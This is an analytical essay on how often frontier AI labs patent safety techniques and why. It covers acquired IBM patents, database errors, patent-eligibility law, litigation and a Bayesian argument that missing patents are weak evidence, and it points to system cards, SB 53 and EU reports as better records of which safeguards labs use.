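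### Anthropic's patents from IBM

The older part of Anthropic's collection would fool a search for safety techniques more easily. GreyB's list includes patents on these subjects:

- detecting adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) by training it with decoys
- training a question-answering system to avoid adversarial attacks
- reducing statistical bias in AI models
- transferring what one model has learned to another without exposing private data
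- training a model across several computers while keeping the data confidential
- working out the reasons behind a system's output

By GreyB's count, 22 of Anthropic's 39 patent documents have filing dates from 2017 to 2020, before the company existed. GreyB nevertheless describes the 2020 peak as a sign of a strong push in innovation. Six of the roughly 17 older inventions on the list concern safety or privacy, so an analyst who overlooked the dates could easily conclude that a third of Anthropic's early patents were on those subjects.

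PatentVest reports that patent office records list IBM on the oldest families, whose priority dates run from 2016 to 2021. The titles support this, as one refers to a "cognitive system", a term IBM used heavily for its Watson products. PatentVest thinks Anthropic owns the patents outright rather than licensing them, but says this still needs checking. An analyst could confirm each transfer and its date in the USPTO's public record of changes in patent ownership.

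Anthropic could use an invention that it bought, but the purchase is weak evidence of that because companies often buy patents in bulk and for legal reasons that have little to do with any one technique. The patent on decoy training shows that somebody at IBM worked on adversarial attacks several years ago. An analyst would need evidence from the product itself before treating the patent as a sign that Claude uses decoy training.

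The simplest precaution is to record both the current owner of each patent family and the company that made the earliest filing. For the families Anthropic owns, the earliest filer would mostly be IBM or Adept.

### Errors in matching names

Anthropic's total also depends on whether a database separates it from Anthropics Technology, an unrelated British company that makes photo-editing software. GreyB's *Anthropics Technology Patents* lists 36 patents and applications for the British company. A search for every assignee whose name starts with "Anthropic" would include these and raise the total from 39 to 75. It would also make Anthropic appear to have let many of its patents lapse, because only 22 percent of the British company's patents are active, compared with all of Anthropic's.

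ETO's *Anthropic*, the company's profile in the PARAT tracker, lists zero patents, the lowest count. This may be because the tracker credits patents to the original applicant, which would be sensible. But the profile also lists only about 11 AI workers at Anthropic, so its data seem to be incomplete or several years old.

Lumenci counts 61 Anthropic patent documents and GreyB counts 39, because Lumenci includes 23 from China, Britain and Japan, while GreyB's country table has none from those countries. The gap of 22 is almost as large as OpenAI's 27 applications for 2025, so anyone comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would need to use the same database for both.

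### What the labs tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing the patents and licences that matter to its business. The company can be liable to investors for serious misstatements, so the description should be more careful than a patent vendor's list.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, is therefore the best place to check whether the company considers the Adept and IBM patents important. SpaceX went public in June, according to Parekh's *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (2026). Its registration statement has to cover rockets and satellites as well as xAI, so any general remark about patents may have little bearing on Grok, xAI's chatbot.

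OpenAI has no public equivalent yet. It confidentially submitted a draft in June 2026, and Parekh expects its share offering next year. Once public, the document should help show how many of OpenAI's patents came from Rain and Rockset, and whether the company relies more on patents or trade secrets.

Such statements describe a company's general policy. They are unlikely to mention a patent on one classifier unless the business depends on it.

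### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Some frontier labs patent heavily. Google's 671 US applications in 2025 are about 25 times OpenAI's total and 96 times Anthropic's. Worldwide, IFI CLAIMS counts 1,672 AI applications from Google, behind only Samsung and Huawei. WIPO counts 1,083 generative AI patent families for Google's parent, Alphabet, between 2014 and 2025, 640 of them published in the last two years. It counts 865 for Microsoft.

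Microsoft has at least one filing that is plainly about safety, the 2023 application on preventing attacks on generative models. The examiner rejected it, but it shows that Microsoft was willing to seek a patent on a defence and disclose how it worked.

Google almost certainly has safety filings too, given how much it files. If only 1 percent of its 671 US applications concerned safety, that would be about seven in a year, as many as Anthropic's total. If the share were the same as among OpenAI's inventions (four out of about 35), there would be more than 70. The real figure could be outside this range, since Google also applies for AI patents on advertising, phones and self-driving cars.

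Agentic AI applications are a good place to start looking for safety techniques. An application for an agent that uses a computer may well describe how the agent asks for permission or how a second model screens its actions, as OpenAI's overlay application does. IFI CLAIMS counts 112 US applications on agentic AI from Microsoft and 91 from Google in 2025. An analyst could read all 203 in a few weeks, which is far more practical than reading everything the two companies file.

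Google DeepMind's inventions may appear under Google or under DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that Google bought in 2014. A search for Google alone could miss work from the laboratory that trains Google's main models. Other teams at Google may build product features such as chatbot filters, and a search limited to DeepMind could miss those.

The older companies also have patents close to what OpenAI is building. PatentVest finds that OpenAI's patents cite Microsoft's about 96 times, IBM's 76 times and Google's 70 times. Microsoft also ranks second in citing OpenAI's patents. These counts include patents on every subject, from text editing to databases, so they don't show that Microsoft or Google invented a particular safety technique first. But they suggest that an analyst who finds a safety method in an OpenAI patent should check the earlier patents it cites for a similar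 method at a larger company.

Meta's filing volume is harder to estimate. WIPO's discussion of the leading American owners of generative AI patents covers Alphabet, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, but not Meta. Meta doesn't necessarily file as little as OpenAI, since a company could have a few hundred patent families and still fall below the top 25. Meta has also run social networks for two decades, so a search for its content filter patents is likely to return many for moderating posts and comments. Some of those inventions could also work on a chatbot's answers, but an analyst would have to read the claims to see whether they cover that use.

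## Why the frontier labs file so few patents

Companies in most industries rely more on secrecy and speed than on patents, so it's not very surprising that OpenAI and Anthropic patent little of what they invent. Google files much more, which is harder to explain because it trains the same kind of model under the same patent law. Most popular explanations fit the two younger labs reasonably well but fit Google badly.

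### How companies protect their inventions

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research executives in 130 manufacturing industries. The executives rated how well various methods protected a new product or production process from competitors, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Method of protection | New processes | New products |
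|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time (being first) | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Learning from production faster than competitors | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Better sales or service | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Levin and colleagues suggest that secrecy works better for processes than for products, because a company can keep a process to itself but wants to advertise and sell a new product. Preference training is a process, because customers buy the finished model without seeing how the lab trained it.

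Drug industry executives rated product patents 6.5 on average, while computer industry executives rated them 3.4. Levin and colleagues think chemical patents work well because anyone can check whether two molecules are identical. Deciding whether parts of two complicated systems "do the same work in substantially the same way" is much harder. Two labs arguing over their chatbots' safety classifiers would face this difficulty.

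*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports on a 1994 survey answered by 1,478 manufacturing research labs. The labs estimated the share of their innovations for which each method of protection had been effective. Secrecy and lead time were each effective for just over 50 percent of product innovations, and patents ranked last among the major methods. For process innovations, secrecy clearly ranked first. The gap in patent effectiveness between drugs and computers was smaller than before, with patents effective for more than half of product innovations in drugs and 40 to 50 percent in computers.

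Cohen and colleagues also asked each lab why it had not patented its most recent unpatented invention. The most common reason was that competitors could legally invent around the patent. Many labs also mentioned the difficulty of showing that the invention was new and the amount they would have to disclose. The cost of applying for a patent and defending it in court deterred smaller firms more than larger ones.

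Neither survey covered software companies. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, used a US Census survey from 2008 to 2015 that covers nearly every kind of business outside farming. They found that few businesses patent, but that those few do most of the R&D. They also found that firms, on average, consider patents on inventions less important than other forms of intellectual property.

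Mezzanotti and Simcoe also found no significant difference between younger and older firms in how they use intellectual property, so Anthropic's age is a poor explanation for its short list of patents. Larger firms protected their inventions much more, which fits Google and Microsoft, and differences in the type of research couldn't easily explain this.

Companies that have a low opinion of patents may still apply for them. Cohen and colleagues cite the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that companies in all twelve industries he studied applied for patents on at least half of their patentable inventions in the early 1980s, even though most of them could have done without. Companies also patent to block competitors, discourage lawsuits and have something to trade in negotiations. So the surveys explain why a lab might not rely on patents for protection, but not why it would file hardly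 any.

### When filing is worthwhile

The reasons for and against filing fit into one inequality. A company gains from filing if

$$d\,e\,V + B > C + L.$$

Here $V$ is what the company would gain by stopping competitors from copying the invention, $d$ is the chance that it could detect and prove the copying, and $e$ is the chance that the patent would be granted and survive in court. $B$ is any other benefit, such as being able to countersue. $C$ is the cost of applying, and $L$ is the loss from telling competitors how the invention works.

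Suppose a lab would gain $10 million by stopping others from copying a training method, but has only a 5 percent chance of proving the copying and a 30 percent chance that the patent holds up. The expected gain is $150,000. If the application costs $50,000, the lab should file unless disclosing the method would cost it more than $100,000. For a filter that competitors' customers can see working, the chance of proving copying might be 50 percent, which raises the expected gain to $1.5 million.

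These numbers are invented, but they show that the cost of applying can't be the main obstacle for a rich company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. A lab with that much money files little because it sees little to gain, has a lot to lose by disclosing, or hasn't made filing routine. However, Anthropic was much smaller when it made the decisions that patent records now show, and its lawyers may have had more urgent things to do.

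The labs have said less about this than outsiders have. OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) describes how the company will use its patents but doesn't explain why it has so few. The idea that it prefers trade secrets comes from observers. The law firm MBHB, for example, found only 11 granted US patents in a quick search and inferred in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) that OpenAI's models appeared to be closely held trade secrets.

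PatKat (2024) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion two months earlier in *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*. By then OpenAI had spent two years filing patent applications on the main uses of ChatGPT, and PatKat took this to mean that any policy "based solely on trade secrets" had ended. When asked whether OpenAI had any patents, ChatGPT still answered that it had none, and that this suited the company's commitment to transparency.

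Both views can be right, since a company can patent one part of an invention and keep another secret. Cohen and colleagues mention chemical firms that do this. OpenAI could likewise patent the arrangement of a safety filter and keep its training examples secret.

### Copying that nobody can see

The owner of a patent on a training method can rarely show that a competitor uses it, because competitors train their models on their own computers. If two chatbots refuse to help with a weapon, one may have learned to do so from people's judgments and the other from a written set of principles, but their answers would rarely show which.

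Manufacturers also find patents on some processes hard to police. A researcher at a chemical company told Cohen and colleagues that for such inventions, "we'll take a second look before patenting".

OpenAI's record fits this explanation. PatentVest finds that the company patents its products but not its model architecture or pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Competitors' screen overlays and policy checks are easier to examine than their training runs.

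But Google DeepMind has applied for a patent on a method of training one model for several tasks in turn, which would be just as hard to detect in a competitor's model. That difficulty evidently doesn't deter a company that files routinely, though it may well deter one that has to be persuaded to file each time.

### Publishing before filing

Labs often describe their safety techniques in papers, and publishing a paper can rule out a patent. Suppose a lab posts a paper on 1 March 2025 about a new way to train a safety classifier. The one-year American grace period lets the lab file until 1 March 2026. The European Patent Office has no general grace period, so the lab would have had to file there by the day the paper appeared. Europe's narrow exceptions cover disclosures that abuse the applicant's rights, such as a breach of confidence, and disclosures at certain official exhibitions, but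 not ordinary research papers.

The one-year grace period in the United States also carries some risk. It mainly protects inventors from their own disclosures, so if another team independently published the same method before the lab did, that paper still counts against the lab's patent application.

OpenAI seems to have filed for a patent on its moderation classifier about eight months after publishing the paper on it. That was in time for a US patent but too late for a European one on anything the paper disclosed. OpenAI had publicly described RLHF by January 2022, so the US deadline for patenting the version it described had passed by January 2023 at the latest. It can still patent later improvements to the method.

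The definition of public disclosure may be getting broader. In *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*, Golan, Cowles and Chaclas (2026) think some recent court rulings suggest that typing an invention into a consumer chatbot could make it public. This is less of a risk for researchers at a frontier lab than for most inventors, because they can use their employer's models internally.

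A lab can still publish a method and patent it. If it files a provisional application the day before posting the paper, it can keep its rights in both places. Once a lab decides to publish, the patent discloses little that competitors can't already read, so $L$ is close to zero. Secrecy therefore can't explain why Anthropic has no known patent on Constitutional AI, a method it has described openly.

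A better explanation is that publishing a paper already gives the lab much of what it would want from a patent. The published method becomes prior art, so no competitor can later get a valid patent on it. This takes no work beyond writing the paper. Publishing doesn't let the lab countersue, though, and it doesn't protect against patents that others applied for earlier.

### Patents that arrive too late

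A company can't sue over a patent until the patent office grants it, which usually takes at least two years. OpenAI replaced its first moderation classifier at about the time the patent application for it became public. By the time a company can enforce a patent on such a technique, competitors may have stopped using anything like it.

Lily Iacurci of IFI CLAIMS, speaking to Axios, linked AI's "rapid evolution" to the range of approaches companies take, from large portfolios to "a few defensive patents" to trade secrets. This link is an inference from filing counts, and the pace of change may not explain why companies differ, since Google's technology changes as quickly as Anthropic's.

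Rapid change is also a weaker reason not to patent a general idea than a particular version of it. An assistant that reads web pages still has to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, as Preamble's 2022 defence does, whatever model it runs on. A lab has good reason not to patent the exact design of a classifier it expects to replace within two years, but that reason wouldn't apply to the idea of having a second model check each action before an agent takes it.

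### Talent and computing power

A lab may not need patents if competitors can't use what they learn from it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A small company that read every detail of Claude's training still couldn't repeat that training. Computing power is what the older surveys call a complementary capability, like a factory or a sales force, and Cohen and colleagues found that companies tend to rely on such capabilities together with lead time.

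The computing power needed to copy a training method protects Anthropic better against small companies than against the competitors it worries about most. Google and OpenAI have enough to copy a method as soon as they understand it. Google also patents heavily, even though its position in computing is as strong as anyone's.

Skilled staff are a less secure advantage, because they can leave. According to attorneys cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, companies are suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets because they are competing for engineers and AI has relatively few other legal protections. It is harder to stop employees from leaving for a competitor in California, which doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid it.

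*Trade Secrets* (2018) examines US states whose courts adopted the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which lets an employer block a former employee from taking a job in which they would inevitably use its secrets. Innovation by individual inventors fell, partly because secrecy replaced patents. The results also fit another explanation, that inventors who couldn't easily change jobs had less reason to show other employers how good they were.

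By that logic, California's rules should push labs towards patents, because secrets leak more easily there. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all based in the state, so the rules can't explain the difference between them. AI researchers can also impress other employers with a paper, which appears much sooner than a patent.

### Whether machine learning can be patented

US law bars patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics, and a machine-learning method can look like mathematics carried out on a computer. This lowers $e$, the chance that a patent will be granted and survive a legal challenge.

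The current test comes from *Alice v. CLS Bank*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2014. It has two steps:

1. Decide whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it isn't, the claim passes.
2. If it is, look for an "inventive concept", meaning something that turns the idea into a patentable application. Telling an ordinary computer to carry out the idea isn't enough.

Alice's patents covered using a computer as a go-between to make sure both sides of a financial trade could pay. The court held that using a go-between this way was an old business practice and that the computer added nothing inventive.

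In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, applied the test to machine learning. Recentive had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations would show. The court ruled that a company can't patent the use of ordinary machine learning on a new kind of data without improving the machine learning itself. Retraining the models as new data came in didn't count as an improvement, because that is how machine learning normally works.

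A broad patent claim to "a classifier that detects dangerous requests" would probably struggle, because it sounds like ordinary machine learning applied to a new kind of data. A claim to a new way of training the classifier, so that it doesn't give too much weight to single loaded words, should have a better chance.

*Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) provides an example of such an improvement. It concerned the DeepMind application on training one model for successive tasks. A model that learns a second task tends to get worse at the first. DeepMind's method estimates how much each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) matters for the first task, then restricts how much the important ones can change while the model learns the second. A lab could conceivably make a similar claim for a method that preserves a chatbot's refusals while training it to write better code.

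An appeal panel at the USPTO had rejected DeepMind's claims as an abstract idea. In September 2025 a review panel that included the office's director reversed that decision because the method improved how the model itself worked. The ruling meant that a patent could cover this kind of method, but the review panel left in place a separate rejection of the claims as obvious.

In August 2025, the USPTO issued guidance telling examiners not to reject a claim as ineligible merely because they were unsure. In November, it made the eligibility ruling binding on its other appeal panels, and in December it announced changes to the examiners' manual to reflect the ruling.

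Courts don't have to follow the patent office, however. In May 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a suit against OpenAI over text-to-video patents owned by a company called MITII. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), the court found that the patents covered an abstract idea and lacked an inventive concept. A lab might now find it easier to get a patent on a training method and still lose it in the first lawsuit. Strict courts weaken OpenAI's own patents but also help it defeat other people's.

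It is too early to tell whether easier eligibility has changed how much the labs file. A new application prompted by the November 2025 announcement would normally become public no earlier than May 2027. The rise in US applications on agentic AI that IFI CLAIMS reported for 2025 mostly reflects decisions made before the announcement. Axios also reported that new US grants on AI had started to level off, but that is little evidence of the effect of rules that arrived at the end of the year.

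Eligibility rules can't explain the gap in filings between the labs, because Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all deal with the same courts and patent office. Strict rules may have made every company less likely to patent its training methods, but some companies still filed hundreds of AI applications a year.

### Reasons specific to safety

A lab may want its competitors to copy a safety technique. If any company's chatbot helped someone build a weapon, the public and lawmakers might turn against all AI companies. A lab that cares about preventing harm also has a more direct reason to share. When a lab wants its technique copied, $V$, the gain from stopping copies, is zero or negative.

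A lab that wants others to use its technique can still patent it and let everyone use it for free, perhaps on the condition that they don't sue the lab. But publishing without a patent is simpler, because a lab that would never enforce a patent gains little by owning one, and competitors' lawyers may advise against using a patented method unless the permission is clear.

Disclosure could also help attackers. A patent application must describe the invention in detail, and such a description of a request-blocking classifier might suggest ways around it. Keller (2026), in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, describes patent filings as the world's largest open-source intelligence database, with a different audience than the patent system's designers intended.

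This argument is strongest for techniques that a lab has never published, such as the exact signs of attempted misuse that its monitoring software checks for, and weak for anything already in a paper. A company can also limit what it reveals by leaving out details that aren't needed to carry out the invention, or by asking the USPTO not to publish the application before grant. Preamble, for example, filed on its defence without publicising the attack. The fear of informing attackers is a plausible reason for not filing, but outsiders have inferred it from what a careful lab would do.

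The clearest public commitment on the subject is OpenAI's pledge to use its patents "only" defensively, as long as the other party does not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates the pledge to 11 October 2024, although OpenAI's page now carries a date in February 2025.

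MBHB considers the pledge close to worthless. Its attorneys argue that a competitor that takes customers from OpenAI, or even criticises it, could count as harming the company. They add that the pledge is a statement on OpenAI's website, which the company can change at any time, and that it probably wouldn't bind anyone who bought the patents. In Syracuse University's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*, the law professor agrees that the pledge's legal backing is unclear, and notes that OpenAI could still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts.

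MBHB reads "harm" about as broadly as the words allow, and a court might not go that far. More important for an analyst counting patents, the pledge doesn't commit OpenAI to filing less. A company must hold patents to use them defensively, so a defensive policy is, if anything, a reason to file more, including on safety techniques the company is happy for others to use.

### What could make the labs file more

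Lawsuits are the most obvious pressure. On 12 November 2026, the Texas company Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies sued OpenAI and Anthropic in Delaware. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* describes the patents in the Anthropic case as covering AI attention, which a model uses to weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives more detail, but ChatGPT wrote the analysis from the two complaints, so its legal judgments deserve some caution.

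By that account, both suits rest on the same five patents. The patent office granted all five in 2025, but the applications date back to August 2015 and January 2016. Flinn has so far relied on only a small selection of the patents' 1,080 claims. It accuses the labs of using its inventions in training, reasoning, memory, search and software agents. No court has yet decided whether the patents are valid or whether either lab infringes them.

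The suits show that ideas in AI don't always become obsolete before a patent is useful, which weakens one explanation for filing little. An application from 2015 is now causing trouble for products launched a decade later. Another explanation, that infringement is hard to detect, seems to hold. According to the analysis, the visible evidence of infringement is weak relative to the commercial stakes, and it is unclear whether the models' internal workings match what the patents claim.

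Ten weeks before the Flinn cases, IPWatchdog reported another suit in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (2026).

More patents would help the labs against some opponents but not others. Levin and colleagues describe how new semiconductor companies built up patents so that established firms would have to trade licences with them. Cohen and colleagues found the same use of patents in other industries where one product combines many separately patentable parts, as a chatbot does. OpenAI could use its patents this way in a dispute with Google or Microsoft. A countersuit would not work against a patent owner that sells no products, because it has nothing that could infringe. In 2024, attorneys told Bloomberg Law that they expected OpenAI to face suits from such companies as well as from competitors.

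Trade-secret cases could lead the labs to file more patents or fewer. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its confidential information through former xAI employees. According to Law360's case page, *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025), a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 without letting xAI amend its complaint again, because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. If labs conclude that they can't stop secrets from leaving with their staff, patents become more attractive. A few large victories for companies that sue over secrets would make patents less attractive.

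Stock-market listings, which SpaceX has completed and Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing, probably encourage companies to file more patents. A wealthy listed company is an appealing target for patent owners, and its investors may ask what stops competitors from copying its products. To prepare for those questions, lawyers could start filing patents on inventions that researchers used to publish without patenting.

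That would raise the number of safety patents without changing the number of safety techniques in use. The rise would also take a while to show. If OpenAI or Anthropic had responded to the Flinn suits by starting to file on new inventions the next day, the applications would normally become public in May 2028.

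## What an absence of patents means, and which other records can settle it

Finding no patents on a safety technique is very weak evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't use it, because both companies rarely file patents. It would be stronger evidence for a company that patents most of its inventions. The documents that labs publish when they release a model are often a better source, and a California law and the EU's AI Act now require some of them.

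### What an empty search can mean

Suppose the analyst looks for a lab's patent on a request-blocking classifier and finds none. There are at least five possible explanations:

- The lab doesn't use such a classifier.
- The lab uses one and keeps it secret.
- The lab uses one and has published the method without patenting it, as OpenAI did with RLHF.
- The lab has filed an application that isn't public yet.
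- The patent is public, but under words or an owner that the search didn't cover, such as a start-up that supplied the filter.

A better search can find patents with unusual wording or unexpected owners, and most pending applications will eventually be published. But no patent search can distinguish a lab that doesn't use a classifier from one that uses it and never applies for a patent.

### How far silence should move a probability

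Let $p$ be the chance that a search finds a patent if the lab uses the technique, and $q$ the chance that it finds one if the lab doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the analyst should multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of an empty search, which is

$$\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

All the inputs below are illustrative, including the starting probability of 50 percent.

A lab might patent 2 percent of the safety techniques it uses and 0.1 percent of those it doesn't. If every patent is visible, the likelihood ratio for finding no patent is $0.98/0.999 = 0.981$, which lowers the probability that the lab uses a technique from 50 to 49.5 percent. For a company that patents 60 percent of the techniques it uses and 5 percent of the others, the ratio is $0.40/0.95 = 0.42$, and the probability falls from 50 to about 30 percent. If only a quarter of that company's filings are public so far, $p$ drops to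 15 percent and $q$ to 1.25 percent, and finding no patent lowers the probability only to about 46 percent.

| Company | $p$ | $q$ | Probability of use after an empty search | Probability of use after finding a patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely files | 2% | 0.1% | 49.5% | 95% |
| Files often, everything public | 60% | 5% | 30% | 92% |
| Files often, a quarter public | 15% | 1.25% | 46% | 92% |

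A patent can be much stronger evidence than the absence of one. The likelihood ratio for an absence stays close to 1 whenever $p$ is small, but the ratio for a patent is $p/q$, which can be large even when both numbers are tiny. The publication delay shrinks $p$ and $q$ in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the last column. However, the analyst would find a patent from the first company in only about one search in a hundred.

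The 95 percent is probably too optimistic, since inventors reported that only about 55 percent of their patents were in commercial use. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the lab almost never patents a technique it doesn't use. If the lab patented 1 percent of those techniques instead of 0.1 percent, finding a patent would raise the probability only to 67 percent. An empty search would still leave it at 49.7 percent.

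If a company patents 5 percent of the techniques it doesn't use, it would have to patent about 89 percent of those it does use for the absence of a patent to lower the probability that it uses a technique from 50 to 10 percent. The search would also have to find all of those patents. Finding no patents on twenty techniques is still weak evidence, since a single decision not to file could explain all twenty results.

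For a lab that rarely files patents, finding none therefore barely changes the starting probability that it uses a technique. An analyst who was 95 percent sure that a chatbot had gone through preference training would still be 94.9 percent sure after finding no patent.

### An index that misses most of the growth

Silence also distorts an index that counts patents to track the use of safety techniques across an industry. Suppose the frontier labs account for 70 of 100 uses and patent 2 percent of them, while other companies account for 30 and patent 40 percent. The labs then contribute 1.4 patents on average and the others 12, for a total of 13.4. (These inputs are illustrative too.)

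| What changes | Total uses | Patents | Change in use | Change in patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 13.4 | – | – |
| The labs' uses double | 170 | 14.8 | +70% | +10% |
| The other companies' uses double | 130 | 25.4 | +30% | +90% |
| The labs start patenting 10 percent of their uses | 100 | 19.0 | 0% | +42% |

Growth in the smaller group of users raises the index nine times as much as growth in the larger group. The index also rises by 42 percent when the labs' lawyers file more patent applications but nobody uses anything new.

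Scaling up from the companies whose filings are visible underestimates total use, and the error grows as the labs' uses increase. If those companies patent 40 percent of their uses, dividing all 13.4 patents by 0.40 gives an estimate of 33.5 uses, a third of the true number. After the labs' uses double, the same method gives 37 when the true number is 170.

Analysts can scale up patent counts to estimate the use of safety techniques when the unpatented techniques resemble the patented ones. But patents are missing for reasons connected with the use that analysts want to measure. Some of the labs that put the most safety techniques into chatbots file very few patents, and the training methods that labs have least reason to patent are ones customers can't see. A company's filing policy can also change from year to year, so last year's gap between patents and use is a poor guide to this year's.

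Using a separate patenting rate for the labs doesn't help much. In the example, they would probably have one or two patents, and dividing by 0.02 gives an estimate of 50 or 100 uses, depending on a single patent. To know the 2 percent rate, the analyst would also need a count of the labs' uses from another source, which would make the patents unnecessary.

If the labs' true patenting rate could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent, their 1.4 patents correspond to between 14 and 140 uses. Adding the other companies' 30 uses gives a total of 44 to 170, a range too wide to show whether the labs' uses have doubled.

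### When silence is informative

An absence of patents is more informative when a company usually files many. Suppose six of a company's applications on content filters normally become public each year. If filings arrived independently at a steady rate, the chance of a year with none would be $e^{-6}$, or about 1 in 400. For a company that averages two a year, it would be about 1 in 7. Companies often file in batches, so empty years are more common in practice.

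The analyst should also check the company's patent applications in other fields. If those on speech and search keep appearing as usual, a new filing policy or a slow patent office can't easily explain why the ones on filters stopped. If applications fall in every field at once, either could explain it. Google and Microsoft file enough applications for this comparison, but Anthropic files too few.

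Even a convincing gap in filings mostly shows that the company has stopped inventing filters or no longer thinks them worth patenting. It may still be using its existing filters, since a finished classifier can run for years without another invention. It may also have switched to another safety technique by training its models to refuse requests that a separate filter used to catch. Because of the publication delay, the gap would normally take about 18 months to show.

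### Records that can show use directly

Labs produce other documents about their products, and many of these documents appear at launch. Labs write some voluntarily and others under *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the most powerful AI models, or the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can follow the Code to meet their duties under the AI Act or show in some other way that they comply.

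| Record | What it must contain | When it appears | What the lab may withhold | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary system card or risk report | Nothing in particular | Usually at launch, or every few months | Anything | Outside reviewers, if the lab invites them |
| Product documentation | Nothing in particular, though customers need instructions | Usually at launch | Anything customers don't need | Customers |
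| Research paper | Nothing about use | Before or after launch, or never | Anything | Other researchers |
| SB 53 transparency report | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and related steps | By the time of deployment | Trade secrets and sensitive security details | California's Attorney General |
| EU Model Report | All safety mitigations for the risks covered, and their limits | By market launch, or up to 15 working days later | Very little from the regulator, much more from the public | The EU's AI Office |

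Product documentation is the simplest of these records to use. A developer who pays for a moderation service has to know which categories it flags and which version is running. Developers could read about OpenAI's second moderation classifier when it launched, probably before the patent application on the first one was public. Customers can also send test requests to see what gets blocked, but the results often can't show whether a separate classifier blocked a request or the model itself refused it.

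A system card describes a new model's tests and safeguards. A risk report usually covers several months and makes a case about how dangerous the lab's models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its staff's use of its models. It covers automated checks after the fact, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) and classifiers that block actions. Internal monitoring isn't commercial use, so the analyst still has to find out which of these safeguards also run in the products Anthropic sells.

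Labs describe their safeguards in their own terms, which makes them hard to compare. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or disprove. "We monitor for misuse", for example, could describe a classifier that reads every conversation or an employee who looks at a few each week.

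### Research papers

Papers cover some of the techniques that patents miss. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a review for the think tank IAPS, includes 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated January 2022 to July 2024. The reviewers looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in their titles and a first author at one of the three companies. They put each paper in the best-fitting category.

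Thirty-one papers, or 39 percent, were about improving the use of human feedback in training, the category that includes RLHF and Constitutional AI. Another 19 were on interpretability, 10 on robustness and 9 on safety evaluations. Neither RLHF nor Constitutional AI has a known patent from its developer, so someone who measured these labs' safety research by their patents would have missed the largest category almost completely.

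A paper doesn't show that a technique is in a product unless its authors say so, as OpenAI's researchers did for the moderation classifier. Labs also publish selectively. Delaney and colleagues point out that their method misses unpublished work, probably more in some fields than in others. Interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, but some robustness research could teach attackers how to get around a defence. Labs may therefore be especially reluctant to describe the classifiers that matter most for blocking weapons requests.

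The review found no papers on controlling untrusted AIs, meaning techniques that limit the harm a model can do even if it doesn't share its developer's aims. Two years later, Anthropic's risk report described monitoring and sandboxing for much the same purpose. The labs may have started this work after July 2024, but the lack of papers didn't mean they would ignore the subject.

Searches for papers can miss relevant records, just as patent searches can. A fault in the reviewers' code left almost a quarter of the relevant papers out of the first version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* and made one category wrongly look empty. IAPS's page for the review still gives the old total of 61 papers.

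The review may be most useful for choosing a starting probability that a company uses a technique. Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. RLHF makes a chatbot more helpful as well as less offensive, so an analyst could reasonably start well above 50 percent for a lab that sells chatbots. The starting probability should be lower for techniques that only reduce a distant risk.

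### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A system card can serve as the report.

Every covered developer must state the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, among other basic facts. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety framework. The framework is a separate public document on how the company handles these risks, including its mitigations. The company must review it every year and publish any important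 change within 30 days.

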